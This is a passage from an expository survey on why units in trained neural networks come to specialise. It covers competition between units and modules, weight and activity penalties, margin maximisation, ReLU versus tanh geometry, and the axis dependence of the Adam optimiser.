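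Their explanation combines the three conditions. By about the sixth pass through the data, the network classifies most examples correctly, and the largest share of the loss comes from examples whose noise makes them resemble the other class. The corrections for these examples reduce a unit's response to some patterns of its own class. A pattern that often activates the unit has a large influence on its weights, so the unit's response to it keeps growing. A pattern that rarely activates the unit has little influence, so the unit's response to it falls and the pattern activates the unit even less. The unit then misclassifies such patterns, and other units have to make up for this.

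The three changes show what the behaviour requires in this set-up, but the explanation for it is less certain. Peiffer and colleagues call it an intuition, and their main support for it is that difficult examples come to dominate the loss at about the time the patterns separate. It does fit 2019 experiments by two of the same researchers, summarised in ISPGroup's *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training*. In those experiments, the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's response to a given example kept the same sign throughout training. Each unit therefore behaved like a binary classifier, and ReLU restricted it to a subset of the examples.

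### Competition by design

Engineers can also build competition into a network. A *mixture of experts* contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each input to one or a few of them. Only the chosen experts process the input and learn from the error on it.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) created a similar effect without a separate router. They divided a hidden layer of 512 units into modules and, for each image, kept only the module with the strongest total activity, setting all the others to zero. They also added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the class labels. One favours a clear winner for each image, and the other favours equal use of the modules across many images.

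The balance term is there to prevent a collapse. Without it, a module that starts out slightly more responsive receives more images, learns more from them and becomes even more responsive, until it handles every image. An ordinary network has some protection against this because any error the large units leave still affects every unit active on the input. In a routed layer, an error on an image sent to module 1 does not train module 2 on that image.

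Rossigneux and Haroun trained networks with four modules on 100 classes of photographs. They used *mutual information* to measure how closely the choice of module was related to the class. This measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most about 1.39 with four equally used modules.

| | Ordinary network | Competing modules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Mutual information between module and class | 0.036 | 0.649 |
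| Extra damage to a module's own classes when it is removed, earlier layer | 10.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Extra damage to a module's own classes when it is removed, later layer | 6.8 points | 18.2 points |

For comparison, the ordinary network's layer was divided into blocks in the same way, and the block with the strongest activity was identified. Competition made the modules far more selective in their responses but lowered accuracy by about one point. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The ablation results were more mixed. Each class was assigned to the module that won its images most often, and the drop in accuracy on a module's own classes was compared with the drop on all the others. In the earlier layer, the ordinary network's blocks scored almost as high on this causal measure as the competing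 modules. The difference was large only in the later layer.

Competing modules and a learned router performed similarly with four modules. With 16, the router network's accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the competing modules. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with all the modules switched on. Which module was strongest still depended on the class, but a single module could no longer perform the task reliably by itself, because it had learned alongside the others. These results concern groups of units, and individual units inside a module may still respond to a mix of features.

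### Why redundant units remain

If a network has more units than it needs, the shared error doesn't push every unit toward a different feature. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming and readout weights that point the same way. Their outputs add up, so a single larger unit could replace them. If each unit's incoming and readout weights are joined into one vector, and the two vectors have lengths 3 and 4, the replacement's vector has length 5, because a unit's output is proportional to the square of that length and 9 + 16 = 25. Once the pair fits its feature, no error remains to push the two units apart. The two ReLU copies that Li and colleagues studied did separate, but only because one direction could not fit both of the teacher network's units.

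Mutual alignment can even create such copies. In Pinson's network with very small starting weights, so many units became nearly parallel that merging them reduced the number of units from 250 to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With more conventional starting weights, the units aligned less, and merging them did affect the loss. Merging also affected the loss when there were 2,000 training images.

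Other units are redundant because they have stayed small. As the units that have grown reduce the error, every gradient shrinks, and the rest remain near their starting values. Pinson uses this to explain why engineers can often remove units with small weights after training. Removing them early in training is riskier, since a small unit may belong to a group that learns slowly and hasn't started to grow. Target directions can also change after the first drop in the loss, so some late units may still grow.

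Some units look redundant but are not. In networks trained on modular addition, for example, units that share a frequency have different phases, which cancel unwanted terms in the output. Counting only one unit per frequency as useful would underestimate how many units the network uses.

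## Do pressures for small weights and low activity favour specialised units?

Two networks that compute the same function make the same errors, so the error can't favour the one with specialised units. But training often adds other penalties to the error. *Weight decay* penalises the sum of squared weights, and researchers who model the brain often penalise the units' activity as well. If specialised units can compute the same function with smaller weights or less activity, these penalties favour them.

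In a linear network, pressures for small weights and low activity can't favour specialised units, because rotating a hidden layer changes neither the sum of squared weights nor the sum of squared activities. Something else has to distinguish the units' own axes from other directions, and in a theory from neuroscience it is the constraint that activity can't be negative.

### The cost of staying above zero

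Biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, asked which arrangement of units is cheapest under these two conditions. In their model, the activity of unit j is a weighted sum of *factors* (independent properties of the input) plus a bias:

zⱼ = mⱼ₁e₁ + mⱼ₂e₂ + … + bⱼ.

Each factor e has mean 0 and variance σ², and ranges from −a to a. The energy is the average of zⱼ², summed over all units.

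The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Since the factors have mean 0, the mean of zⱼ is just the bias, which therefore contributes bⱼ² to the average of zⱼ². The bias must be large enough to keep zⱼ from falling below zero. Because the factors are independent, they can all take the values that lower zⱼ most at the same time, so the smallest bias that works is a(|mⱼ₁| + |mⱼ₂| + …).

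For two factors with a = 1, a unit with weights (1, 0) needs a bias of 1. A unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) has the same variance (0.64 + 0.36 = 1) but needs a bias of 1.4. Together with a second mixed unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), it carries the same information as two pure units. The penalty on the squared biases is 2 × 1.4² = 3.92 for the mixed units and 2 for the pure units.

With the smallest possible biases, the total energy of any number of units is

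(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |mⱼₖ| |mⱼₗ|,

where C is the total variance of the units. Whittington and colleagues hold C fixed, since otherwise the network could save energy by carrying no information. The first part is then the same for every arrangement, and the second part is zero only if each unit has at most one nonzero weight. The cheapest arrangements are therefore exactly those in which no unit mixes factors. Several units may still share a factor.

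In a trained network, the task and the weight penalty together take the place of the fixed variance. Without a weight penalty, the network could keep halving its activity and doubling its readout weights indefinitely. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors. With non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, each unit came to represent one factor. When they removed any one of these constraints, the units mixed factors. Sparsity constraints did not separate the factors, so Whittington and colleagues attribute the benefit of ReLU to its non-negative output rather than to how often it outputs zero.

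They also trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers. When the inputs were linear mixtures of the factors, the factors separated in every layer. When each input was cubed, the factors separated only in the later layers. This fits the theory, since the early layers have to undo the cubing before any unit can vary linearly with a factor.

### Units that switch off

The calculation assumes that a unit's activity is a linear function of the factors. This isn't true of a ReLU unit that is sometimes off, and the difference matters more than the experiments suggest. The published version of one theorem left out the linearity assumption, and Whittington and colleagues show in a later correction that the theorem is false without it.

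In Whittington and colleagues' counterexample, two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two blended signals, u and v, which four ReLU units without biases represent as φ(u), φ(−u), φ(v) and φ(−v). At most one unit of each pair is active at a time, so the energy is the average of u² + v², which is 2/3. The lowest-energy arrangement of linear units with the same sum of squared readout weights has an energy of 4/3. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no non-negative arrangement with that sum can have an energy below 2/3.

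Mixed units can therefore be among those with the lowest energy. The pure units φ(e₁), φ(−e₁), φ(e₂) and φ(−e₂) match them, with an energy of 2/3 and the same sum of squared weights. Low energy can't explain specialisation in opposed pairs of ReLU units like these, so the case that it favours specialised units in ReLU networks in general depends on experiments.

### When mixing is cheaper

Even for linear units, the theory applies only when the factors are independent, and the properties of real inputs rarely are. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when units specialise for any dataset. They found that specialisation depends most on which combinations of extreme factor values can occur.

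Consider a unit that mixes two properties, or *sources*, s₁ and s₂:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b.

The alternative is a pair of units, w₁s₁ + b′ and w₂s₂ + b″. If the sources have mean 0 and are uncorrelated, the mixed unit's energy is

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b²,

with angle brackets for averages over the data. The pair's energy has the same first two terms, followed by b′² + b″². Mixing is therefore cheaper only if

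b² < b′² + b″².

The weight penalties don't affect this comparison, as Dorrell and colleagues prove.

Suppose both weights are 1 and both sources have a minimum of −1. Each separate unit needs a bias of 1, so the squared biases add up to 1 + 1 = 2. If the sources sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separate units have the lower penalty. If the sum of the sources never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so the mixed unit has the lower penalty. The penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

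For correlated sources, and for any number of them, the cheapest arrangement has one source per unit if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

holds for every possible mixture w of two or more sources. Here the minima are over the data, and each source has its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from its mean than its maximum. (A unit can carry either s or −s, and this choice needs the smaller bias.) Since w can contain negative weights, the condition tests every combination of high and low values, not only the one where all sources are low.

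The middle term reflects correlation. When sources tend to rise and fall together, a mixed unit's activity varies more, which uses more energy. In the example where the sum never falls below −1.2, separate units would again use less energy than that mixture if the average product ⟨s₁s₂⟩ were above 0.28, because 1.44 + 2 × 0.28 = 2.

To see the condition geometrically, suppose each example is a point with coordinates s₁ and s₂, and a rubber band is stretched around all the points. If the sources are uncorrelated and both have a minimum of −1, the units separate when the band encloses the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The line s₁ + s₂ = −1.2 is 0.85 from the origin, so if the data stop at this line, part of the circle lies outside the band. For correlated sources, the circle becomes an ellipse.

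Independent sources satisfy the condition because all combinations of their extremes occur. Strongly dependent sources also satisfy it if all those combinations occur, even rarely. Dorrell and colleagues tested this prediction with two datasets that differed by a single point. With the point included, the rubber band enclosed the ellipse and every unit in the optimal network carried one source, but without it some units mixed the two. Across many generated datasets, the condition correctly predicted which would give separate units, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

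A single point can have this much influence only because the theory requires the network to reconstruct every example exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed errors, the optimal network ignored very rare points.

### Does the range condition hold in nonlinear networks?

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem also assumes linear units, so they trained several kinds of nonlinear network to see whether the pattern still holds. In one task, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region, each as a number from 1 to 9. The hidden units were ReLUs, with penalties on activity and weights.

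When every combination of the two numbers was equally common, each hidden unit represented just one number. Leaving out the corner combinations, where both numbers were extreme, caused more mixing as the missing corners grew, but leaving out combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the corners caused less mixing than missing corners did, even when the two numbers carried the same amount of information about each other. Without the penalties and the requirement that activity be non-negative, the units did not separate even when the numbers were independent.

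A recurrent ReLU network gave a sharper test. It had to produce two waves of different frequencies, and its units separated the waves when the ratio of the frequencies was irrational but mixed them when one frequency was a multiple of the other. The condition explains this difference. If the waves are cos θ and cos 2θ, the second is at +1 whenever the first is at −1, so they never reach their minimum together. Their sum never falls below −1.125, and the bias penalty for a unit that adds them is about 1.27, compared with a total of 2 for separate units. With an irrational ratio, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, including both at −1.

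These experiments support using the range condition to predict which data lead to mixing. They don't establish that saving energy is why ReLU networks separate sources, since in at least some cases opposed pairs of units could have mixed the sources without using more energy. The theory doesn't explain why training avoided those arrangements.

### Large margins and single frequencies

A different argument about small weights applies to modular addition, where each hidden unit usually learns a single frequency. It concerns the network's *margin*. The margin on one example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the network's margin is the smallest of these across all examples. Larger weights produce larger margins, so a fair comparison between networks holds the overall size of the weights fixed. The network with the largest margin at a fixed size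 also needs the smallest weights to reach a given margin.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved what this network looks like for units with φ(z) = z². Each unit has one list of incoming weights for each of the two numbers to be added, and a list of output weights. To make the problem tractable, they first replaced the highest wrong score with the average wrong score. A unit's contribution is then, apart from a constant, the sum over frequencies of

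(size of the wave in the first list) × (size in the second list) × (size in the output list),

provided that the phases match.

Like the cubic correlation described earlier, this product of three sizes favours concentration. A unit that divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies contributes 0.71 times as much as a unit with all its weight on one. With 11 frequencies, the factor is 0.30.

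The full theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) units (88 when p = 23) that are trained on all pairs of numbers. In any such network with the largest possible margin, every unit uses a single frequency, and each frequency appears in at least one unit. Networks whose units mix frequencies can also solve the task perfectly, but their margins are smaller.

The theorem uses an unusual measure of weight size. Let r be the length of the vector containing all of a unit's weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up r² over the units, but Morwani and colleagues use the L₂,₃ norm, which adds up r³, because the output of a z² unit is proportional to r³. Suppose two identical units replace one, each providing half of its output. Each needs a length of about 0.79 times the original, so the sum of r² grows to 1.26 times the original while the sum of r³ stays the same. Ordinary weight decay would thus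 favour a few large units, whereas the L₂,₃ norm lets the network spread its output over many units and all frequencies without a larger penalty.

A ReLU unit's output is proportional to r², so ordinary weight decay is the neutral choice for ReLU networks. The proof doesn't apply to these networks, but Morwani and colleagues trained them as well as z² networks. They measured each unit's purity as the share of its squared incoming weights that belonged to its strongest frequency. Purity was almost exactly 1 in z² networks with an L₂,₃ penalty and around 0.9 in ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay.

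*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, with the activation function zᵏ and a norm based on the power k + 1. In an experiment with four numbers, p = 47 and 2,944 units, nearly every unit again used a single frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly over all frequencies. A unit's contribution is now a product of k + 1 sizes, so mixing frequencies reduces it more. For k = 4, a unit that divides its weights equally between two frequencies contributes 0.35 of what a single-frequency unit does.

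Small weights favour units that match the task's useful features, and such a feature may combine many inputs. Morwani and colleagues also studied *parity*, where the answer depends only on whether an even or odd number of k chosen inputs are negative. With the activation function zᵏ, each unit in the largest-margin network puts equally large weights on all k relevant inputs and none on the rest. A unit that followed a single input would be useless, since no single input helps predict the answer.

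### Penalties that remove connections

Earlier simulations of evolution had suggested that a cost on connections can produce modular networks. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested a similar cost in networks that learn by gradient descent. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and received two seven-bit numbers, a and b. They had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, with a separate group of outputs for each rule. The loss was

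average error on the five rules + l × penalty,

where the penalty averaged |w|^γ over the weights in each layer and added up the results. With γ = 2, this is the usual weight decay. With γ = 1, it is the *L1 penalty*, which tends to set unnecessary weights to zero.

Suppose that a connection with a weight of 1 could be replaced by two connections with weights of 0.5:

| Penalty | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 |
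|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| γ = 1 (L1) | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 2 (weight decay) | 1 | 0.50 |

Weight decay favours spreading the work over many connections, and γ = 0.5 favours concentrating it. L1 is neutral in this case, but it pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so a weight that contributes little disappears, whereas the pull of weight decay weakens as the weight shrinks. Rotation also affects the two penalties differently. Turning the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values to 1.41. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that penalties other than those on squares favour particular axes even when activity can be negative.

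Shi and colleagues measured specialisation by setting each weight to zero in turn and recording how much the outputs for each rule changed. They used these changes to calculate a score that is higher when a weight mainly affects one rule. For the training curves, they estimated the changes from the slopes of the outputs instead. All the scores here are medians over 30 runs.

Without a penalty, the specialisation scores after 5,000 passes through the data were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. An L1 penalty with l = 1 raised the scores of the second and third layers to 0.440 and 0.481. With l = 5, the third layer's score rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes to 0.883 after 5,000. Doubling the penalty to l = 10 made specialisation appear sooner (0.731 after 1,000 passes) but didn't increase the final score (0.874). Weights leading into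 the first layer stayed relatively unspecialised throughout.

The researchers then tested whether the weights for one rule could work alone. For each rule, they kept the most influential quarter of the weights in every layer, excluding any with no measurable influence, and set the rest to zero. In networks with an L1 penalty, the remaining weights computed that rule almost as accurately as the full network but did worse on the other rules. At l = 5, this took far fewer weights than in networks without a penalty, where the selected weights only partly preserved their rule.

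At l = 5, penalties with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 gave compact and specialised sets of weights. With γ = 2, which is ordinary weight decay, the sets were larger and less accurate, and the scores in the deeper layers were lower. Some of this difference may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its form, because at the same l, the L1 penalty (γ = 1) is ten times as steep as the squared one for a weight of 0.05.

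These measurements are of weights, but for the third hidden layer they also give some evidence about units. A weight leading into this layer can affect the output only through the unit it feeds, so if it affects only one rule, that unit must mainly serve that rule. Shi and colleagues don't report how many units this applies to. The network also had separate outputs for the five rules, and an L1 penalty on the readout weights would by itself tend to disconnect each unit from the outputs for the rules it helps least.

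### Does training find the cheapest network?

A theorem about which network has the lowest penalty on weights and activity doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. Training can settle on one that is good enough but not optimal. The link between weight decay and the largest margin is weaker still, because it holds only for the network with the lowest possible loss, in the limit as the weight-decay penalty approaches zero. Morwani et al.'s z² networks did approach the largest margin in practice, but their theory doesn't explain how. He et al. likewise point out that earlier work on margins doesn't explain how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

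Penalties evidently aren't necessary for every kind of specialisation. In He and colleagues' equations for modular addition, one frequency outgrows the others without any penalty, while the weights are still tiny. The two ReLU units that split to match their teacher units also did so without a penalty. Penalties may still sharpen specialisation, as weight decay seemed to do when He and colleagues trained on only some of the pairs.

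One reply is that gradient descent favours small weights even without an explicit penalty. The argument is clearest for classification, where a network that already classifies every example correctly can reduce the loss further by increasing its margins. The loss falls roughly as exp(−margin). If two arrangements have weights of the same overall size but margins of 1 and 0.7, then growing the weights until all the scores are ten times as large gives margins of 10 and 7, and the second arrangement's loss is about 20 times the first's. Continued training therefore favours the arrangement that gets more margin from the same amount of weight. Morwani and colleagues cite several theoretical papers on this effect, including Lyu and Li (2019). For nonlinear networks, however, the guarantees generally cover only points that meet the basic mathematical conditions for a largest margin, and these points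 may not have the largest margin possible.

This effect also comes too late to explain early specialisation, since it begins only once the network classifies the training examples correctly. Small starting weights can produce a similar preference much earlier. At the start of training on modular addition, the network gives all answers about the same probability, and the gradient pushes each unit to raise the correct answer's score relative to the average of the wrong ones. Morwani and colleagues maximised the same quantity, up to a constant, to find the best unit. A pure unit therefore increases this quantity most for a given amount of weight, and so grows fastest. In this task, the explanations based on limited weight and on growth agree because both depend on the same product of three sizes.

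This overlap makes the two explanations hard to tell apart by looking only at the trained network. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a variant of the XOR task in which the four points have a third coordinate that separates the two classes by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, ReLU networks solve the task with two units that respond to the third coordinate. When Δ is small, they use four units, one for each point. The researchers who discovered this switch explained it by which solution is learned faster, but Whittington and Dorrell show that the solution with the smallest penalty switches in the same way. Using a very small Δ to separate the classes requires large weights, which take longer to grow and also incur a larger penalty.

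Whittington and Dorrell suspect that built-in preferences for simple solutions explain why trained networks often resemble the brain, but they describe these preferences as poorly understood. Such preferences seem to have been weak in the networks of Shi and colleagues. After 5,000 passes through the data without a penalty, the deepest layer's weights had less than a third of the specialisation score they reached with an L1 penalty at l = 5.

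## Why does specialisation appear in single units and not in other directions?

Growth and competition can explain why features separate, but not why they separate along single units when directions that combine many units could also carry them. Something in training must make the units' own axes *preferred axes* (also called a privileged basis). A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can do this, and may have done so in the networks of Shi and colleagues. Preferred axes come far more often from the activation function or from an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

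### What a rotation costs a ReLU layer

If we rotate the inputs of two ReLU units, the old readout no longer gives the right answers. For some inputs, no new readout could repair the damage either. Suppose two signals s₁ and s₂ are never negative. Units that carry one signal each pass both on unchanged. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the units output φ((s₁ − s₂)/√2) and φ((s₁ + s₂)/√2):

| Signals (s₁, s₂) | Output with one signal per unit | Output after rotation |
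|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.42, 0.71) |

When s₂ is at least as large as s₁, the rotated layer passes on only their sum, so later layers receive the same values for the first three inputs. A network with spare units can avoid this loss by using pairs of units with opposite weights, so how much information a ReLU layer loses through mixing depends on how many units it has.

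Tanh never merges inputs in this way, because it gives a different output for every sum. It is also almost linear for small sums. For example, tanh(0.1) differs from 0.1 by about a third of a percent. A tanh layer whose sums stay small therefore behaves much like a linear layer, in which all rotations are equally good. Its axes matter only once the sums are large enough to make tanh noticeably nonlinear. ReLU's axes matter however small the sums are, because its corner is at zero.

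### Why one-sided functions favour single units

The activation function also determines which inputs change a unit's weights. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares ReLU and tanh in networks with one hidden layer. The networks had to sort inputs from four clusters with random centres into two classes, with two clusters in each class. Training changed only the incoming weights, and the readouts were fixed at +1 or −1.

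Take a unit whose output should rise for clusters A and B, which belong to the same class. If the network is about equally wrong on every cluster, A pulls the unit's weight vector towards its own centre with a strength proportional to φ′, the slope of the activation function at the unit's current sum for A. The same holds for B. Suppose that the random starting weights give a sum of 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B:

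| Activation function | Pull towards A | Pull towards B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Tanh | 0.18 | 0.79 |

With ReLU, the unit's weights move only towards cluster A, so its initial preference for A grows. Softplus has the same effect, but more weakly. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so the cluster that already produces a strong response has little further influence on the weights, and the unit's response to the other cluster catches up.

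The trained networks behaved accordingly. Almost all tanh units turned towards the direction that separates the two classes, so they responded alike to both clusters of a class. Some ReLU units did the same, but others came to prefer one cluster within a class. Alleman and colleagues also tried to read other groupings of the four clusters from the hidden layer, such as A and C against B and D. This became easier during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks.

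Specialisation appears along unit axes partly because, in a ReLU or softplus network, a unit's weighted sum controls how strongly each input changes that unit's weights. A small preference in one unit can therefore reinforce itself. A direction that cuts across many units has no such control of its own, because any input that activates one of those units can change it.

It may also explain why Saha and colleagues found that softplus networks separated two tasks into different units, while tanh networks separated them along rotated directions. Tanh units tend to even out their preferences, and where their sums are small, a rotated separation works as well as one along units. This last point is a conjecture, because the networks of Alleman and colleagues had only one task.

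One-sidedness alone may not explain why units specialise. In the example above, a tanh that outputs zero for negative sums would let A alone attract the unit, as ReLU does, although with a strength of only 0.18. But in the multitask experiments of 2019, most networks with this function formed as few clusters of units as those with ordinary tanh. The flattening at large positive sums may therefore matter as much as the cut-off at zero.

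Tanh units can also come to prefer single clusters when no straight line separates the classes. Alleman and colleagues tested this with a version of XOR, placing the four centres at the corners of a square and giving opposite corners the same label. The two classes then have the same average, so the direction that had separated them disappears. All units in both kinds of network developed preferences within a class. When the researchers moved the centres so that a straight line could separate the classes even slightly, nearly all tanh units followed the class instead, while the share of ReLU units that preferred one cluster fell gradually.

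### Moving the axes

If the activation function makes the units' axes special, applying it along other axes should make those special instead. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* using small *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits or small photographs. Bird's activation functions acted along chosen directions that rarely lined up with the units. For tanh, one can do this by rotating the layer's values, applying tanh to each coordinate and rotating the result back.

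The experiment excluded other likely causes of alignment. The networks learned by gradient descent with momentum, which favours no axes. The random starting weights favoured none either, and the loss included no penalty terms. The measurements used a layer's values before tanh was applied to them, so any alignment had to come from the learned weights and not from tanh bending those values directly.

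To detect alignment, Bird treated each image's activity in the layer as an arrow and counted the arrows inside a cone extending about 26 degrees either side of its centre line. Bird then rotated the cone through the plane containing two axes. If arrows gather around the axes, the count rises each time the cone passes over an axis.

Before training, the count was low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell in alignment with the axes along which tanh acted. The units' own axes and random axes gave almost no signal. The count reached about 90% of the images in some planes but stayed near zero in many others, so the activity was concentrated around only some of the available axes.

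This is good evidence that the choice of activation function can cause alignment, but it is harder to predict whether activity will point towards the preferred directions or away from them. Activity consistently pointed away from them with one unusual activation function, which was built on evenly spread directions that were not at right angles to each other.

Alignment is also not enough for specialisation, because the images gathered around one axis might have nothing in common. Bird offers preliminary evidence that some of these groups do have something in common. One direction in a network trained on photographs had negative activity for ships and aeroplanes and positive activity for frogs, horses and deer, which could mean that it distinguished sky and water from land. But Bird hand-picked these examples and acknowledges that their interpretation is subjective, and some other directions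 showed no such differences between categories.

### Must two networks have the same axes?

Independently trained networks often have similar units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it should be more alike.

Corresponding layers of two networks, A and B, are *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns the weighted sums in A's layer into those in B's. They are *strongly aligned* if each of A's sums equals the sum of one particular unit in B, apart from a rescaling. Rotating the units preserves weak alignment but generally destroys strong alignment.

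The main theorem covers ReLU and softplus networks. If A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every *used* axis of A at the earlier layer matches an axis of B. For ReLU, an axis is used if the unit's sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the resulting nonlinear effect reaches the next layer.

The argument for ReLU depends on the crease that a unit puts into the network's function where its sum is zero. Suppose A has units φ(s₁) and φ(s₂), where the signals can now also be negative, and B has the rotated units φ((s₁ − s₂)/√2) and φ((s₁ + s₂)/√2). Before the activation function, the layers are weakly aligned, since one is a rotation of the other. Afterwards, A's outputs have creases along s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 0, while B's have creases along the diagonals. A linear map can't move a crease, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if they use these units.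 For the next layers to be weakly aligned, both networks must have their creases in the same places, and so must have matching units.

The theorem also gives a measure of how hard a task is for a layer. Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given design can solve the task to the required accuracy, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. Then

share of A's axes that match ≥ m/d.

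If the task requires at least 60 used axes in a layer of 100 units, at least 60% of the axes match.

A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer, instead of at every layer. If two *minimal* networks meet this condition, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. Minimal means roughly that no unit's function is redundant given the others. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*, because alignment at one layer forces alignment at the layer before it. Other versions of both theorems allow small errors in the weak alignment and guarantee that most of the relevant axes match approximately. These guarantees contain constants that nobody has yet calculated for a real network.

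The theory doesn't determine what each axis represents. Two networks could satisfy every theorem while each unit in one responds to the same mix of features as its counterpart in the other. Contravariance can therefore explain why particular axes recur, but not why a unit would represent a single feature.

Minimality is also a strong condition. The network in which Pinson could merge many near-parallel units was far from minimal. The theorem also doesn't cover opposed pairs of ReLU units that pass on a signal unchanged, because their creases cancel. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks probably use many of their axes, because models keep improving as engineers make them larger. They acknowledge that only measurements, such as ablating units or retraining with narrower layers, can settle this.

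Another gap is that gradient descent doesn't spread weights evenly over all possible settings, so a set of settings with zero volume need not have zero probability after training. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour these exceptions, but they leave the question open.

They also discuss earlier measurements of image networks trained from different random starts. A linear map matched two networks well before each activation function but much less well after it, and the match recovered at the next layer. They take the drop as a sign that the networks use their activation functions. The drop also suggests that the two networks' axes agreed only partly, because if every unit had matched a partner with the same sign, applying ReLU to both would have preserved the match.

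### Why Adam has preferred axes

Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because its steps rotate along with the coordinates. *Adam*, the most common optimiser for large networks, depends on the axes because it scales the step for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's recent slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares, so weights with small slopes move about as fast as weights with large ones.

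On its first step, Adam moves each weight by a fixed amount against the sign of its slope. Suppose the loss falls fastest when two weights move in the direction (1, 0). Gradient descent and Adam then both change only the first weight. If the coordinates are turned by 30 degrees, the same direction becomes (0.87, 0.5). Gradient descent still takes the same step, but Adam moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1), which is 15 degrees off.

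*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares nine optimisers on models of the form W = UVᵀ. Such a model is a linear network with one hidden layer, so we can rotate its hidden units without changing the function it computes. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam, a variant of Adam that uses one scale for all weights, treat rotated hidden layers alike, but Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor don't.

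The task was to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (one built from only three independent patterns) from so few measurements that infinitely many matrices fitted the data. The result therefore depended on the optimiser. Relative to the size of the true matrix, the error was at most 0.313 in every run of the first group and at least 0.337 in every run of the second. The groups separated less cleanly for larger matrices, where signum and Shampoo were exceptions.

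Adam's sensitivity to rotation caused only part of its disadvantage. Adam had an error of 0.570, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. Singh also tried a version that adjusts step sizes for each row of weights and still treats rotated hidden layers alike. This version had an error of 0.461, so restoring the symmetry closed about 30% of the gap. Singh attributes the rest to the unequal step sizes themselves.

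These experiments show that Adam's results can depend on a choice of axes that makes no difference to the function, but they did not measure specialisation. The error depends only on the product UVᵀ, which stays the same however we rotate the hidden units, so we can't use it to tell whether a unit carries one pattern or a blend.

The same is true of *attention*, the part of a language model that determines which words influence one another. An attention head multiplies two sets of weights together, and rotating both in the same way doesn't change the result. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two copies in each pair started with the same function, but their attention weights were rotated relative to each other. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent or scalar-Adam, the copies continued to match to within rounding error. With Adam, they diverged on the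 first step, and by the end of training the products of their attention weights differed by 56%.

### Adam on a small classification task

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer to specialisation in *The Rich and the Simple*, which studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and fixed readouts. In their data, one class formed a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it.

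With gradient descent, nearly all units pointed left or right along the horizontal axis, and the boundary between the classes was a straight line. With Adam, the units formed three groups, one pointing left, one to the upper right and one to the lower right. The boundary bent between the two right-hand clusters and came closer to the best possible one.

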